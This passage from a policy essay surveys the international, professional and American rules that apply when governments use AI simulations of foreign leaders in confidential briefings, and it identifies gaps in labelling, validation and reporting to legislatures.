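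The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires countries that ratify it to ensure adequate transparency and oversight, including for identifying AI-generated content, but each country decides how. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. A conference of the participating countries reviews how they carry it out and could examine a country's general rules on labelling, but it is very unlikely to see a briefing about Verel.

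### Pollsters and psychiatrists

Survey researchers have gone further than governments in writing standards for simulated people, because synthetic respondents compete with their work. ESOMAR, a global association of research firms, extended researchers' duty of transparency to AI and synthetic data in the 2025 edition of its international code. It has also published 20 questions for buyers of AI-based research to ask suppliers. The American Association for Public Opinion Research requires members who release survey results to disclose whom they questioned and how, so presenting simulated responses as an ordinary poll would violate its rules.

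These codes bind researchers, and the associations enforce them mainly by acting on complaints against members. If a government bought a simulated survey of Karvian voters from an ESOMAR member, the firm would have to be open with the government about its method. The code would not require the government to disclose that method to its president or prime minister. The codes also were not written for simulations of a single leader.

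Since 1973, the American Psychiatric Association's "Goldwater rule" has barred members from publicly giving a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined that person and have proper authorisation. A psychiatrist who discussed the real Verel's mental state on television could break the rule, but a confidential persona file is not a public statement.

### What the rules leave out

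An analyst could follow the narrowest reading of the American labelling and citation rules and still mislead the president. A note at the top of the briefing might disclose that AI contributed to it, and an endnote might name the platform and quote the question about the ports. The sentence about the generals would still appear in the text with nothing beside it to show that it came from a simulation. A careful reviewer applying Directive 203 should object, but that depends on the reviewer's judgement.

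The table gives the nearest American rule for each of three missing duties.

| Missing duty | Nearest rule | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Label a simulated statement for its final reader | The AI notice in ODNI's 2025 directive | Discloses only that AI was involved, has security exceptions and may no longer apply |
| Validate a persona | Testing under the same directive and the 2026 White House memorandum | Covers AI systems, with no requirement to compare a persona with the real person |
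| Tell a legislature about reliance on a simulation | ODNI's reports to Congress on the quality of analysis | Covers selected products, not the part a simulation played in a decision |

The British and European rules above don't impose these duties for confidential briefings either. In the United States, a separate law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but an agency could easily conclude that one use of a simulation is too minor to report.

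One version of Congress's 2024 intelligence bill would have required a briefing on whether Directives 203 and 206 gave analysts enough guidance on using AI, citing it and being open with readers about it. AGORA's database of AI legislation, which carries the text as *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Sec. 909*, lists that version as defunct. Even if it had passed, the section would not have required anyone to report decisions that relied on AI.

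The Pentagon has set stricter rules for AI-generated code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input", a label that no published rule applies to a simulated president's opinion. Software teams must record the models and versions they used, and people must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety.

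### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Governments have good reasons to keep the details of a simulation secret. Verel could use the details to mislead the simulation, and his persona file might expose the only source on his finance minister. It could also cause a diplomatic row if allies learned that a government was simulating their leaders.

There is also a reasonable case for flexible rules. Requirements written for one generation of models may not suit the next, and officials who have to fill in a form before every question may turn to private chatbots that nobody logs. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, has argued that the agency cannot wait for an approach without risk. In remarks quoted by ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), he promised to experiment and then "course correct as we go". To do that with a leader simulation, the agency would need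 to find out when the simulation had been wrong, and no published rule requires it to track the simulation's accuracy.

Critics of the 2026 memorandum want more outside control. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the memorandum removed the earlier framework's protections without replacing them (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. EPIC is concerned mainly with rights and privacy, which a simulation of a foreign president may not affect.

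A better argument for outside scrutiny of simulated advisers is that most of the people who would check them work for the government that uses them, and may be reluctant to question a simulation whose answers please the president. Outsiders have found such failures before. In 2004, Lord Butler's inquiry in Britain criticised the government's public dossier on Iraqi weapons for not making clear how limited the intelligence was. The intelligence assessments behind the dossier contained warnings about those limits, but the dossier did not include them in full.

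Secrecy is a reason to withhold Verel's persona file from the public, but not to let the president believe that real generals have urged a closure. It also leaves room for some scrutiny by legislators, because the congressional intelligence committees and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already handle secret material. However, members may leak what they read, and officials may avoid asking a simulation about an unpopular policy if a political opponent could later see the question. A committee could reduce the second problem by asking which simulations informed briefings and how the agency tested them, without demanding every transcript.
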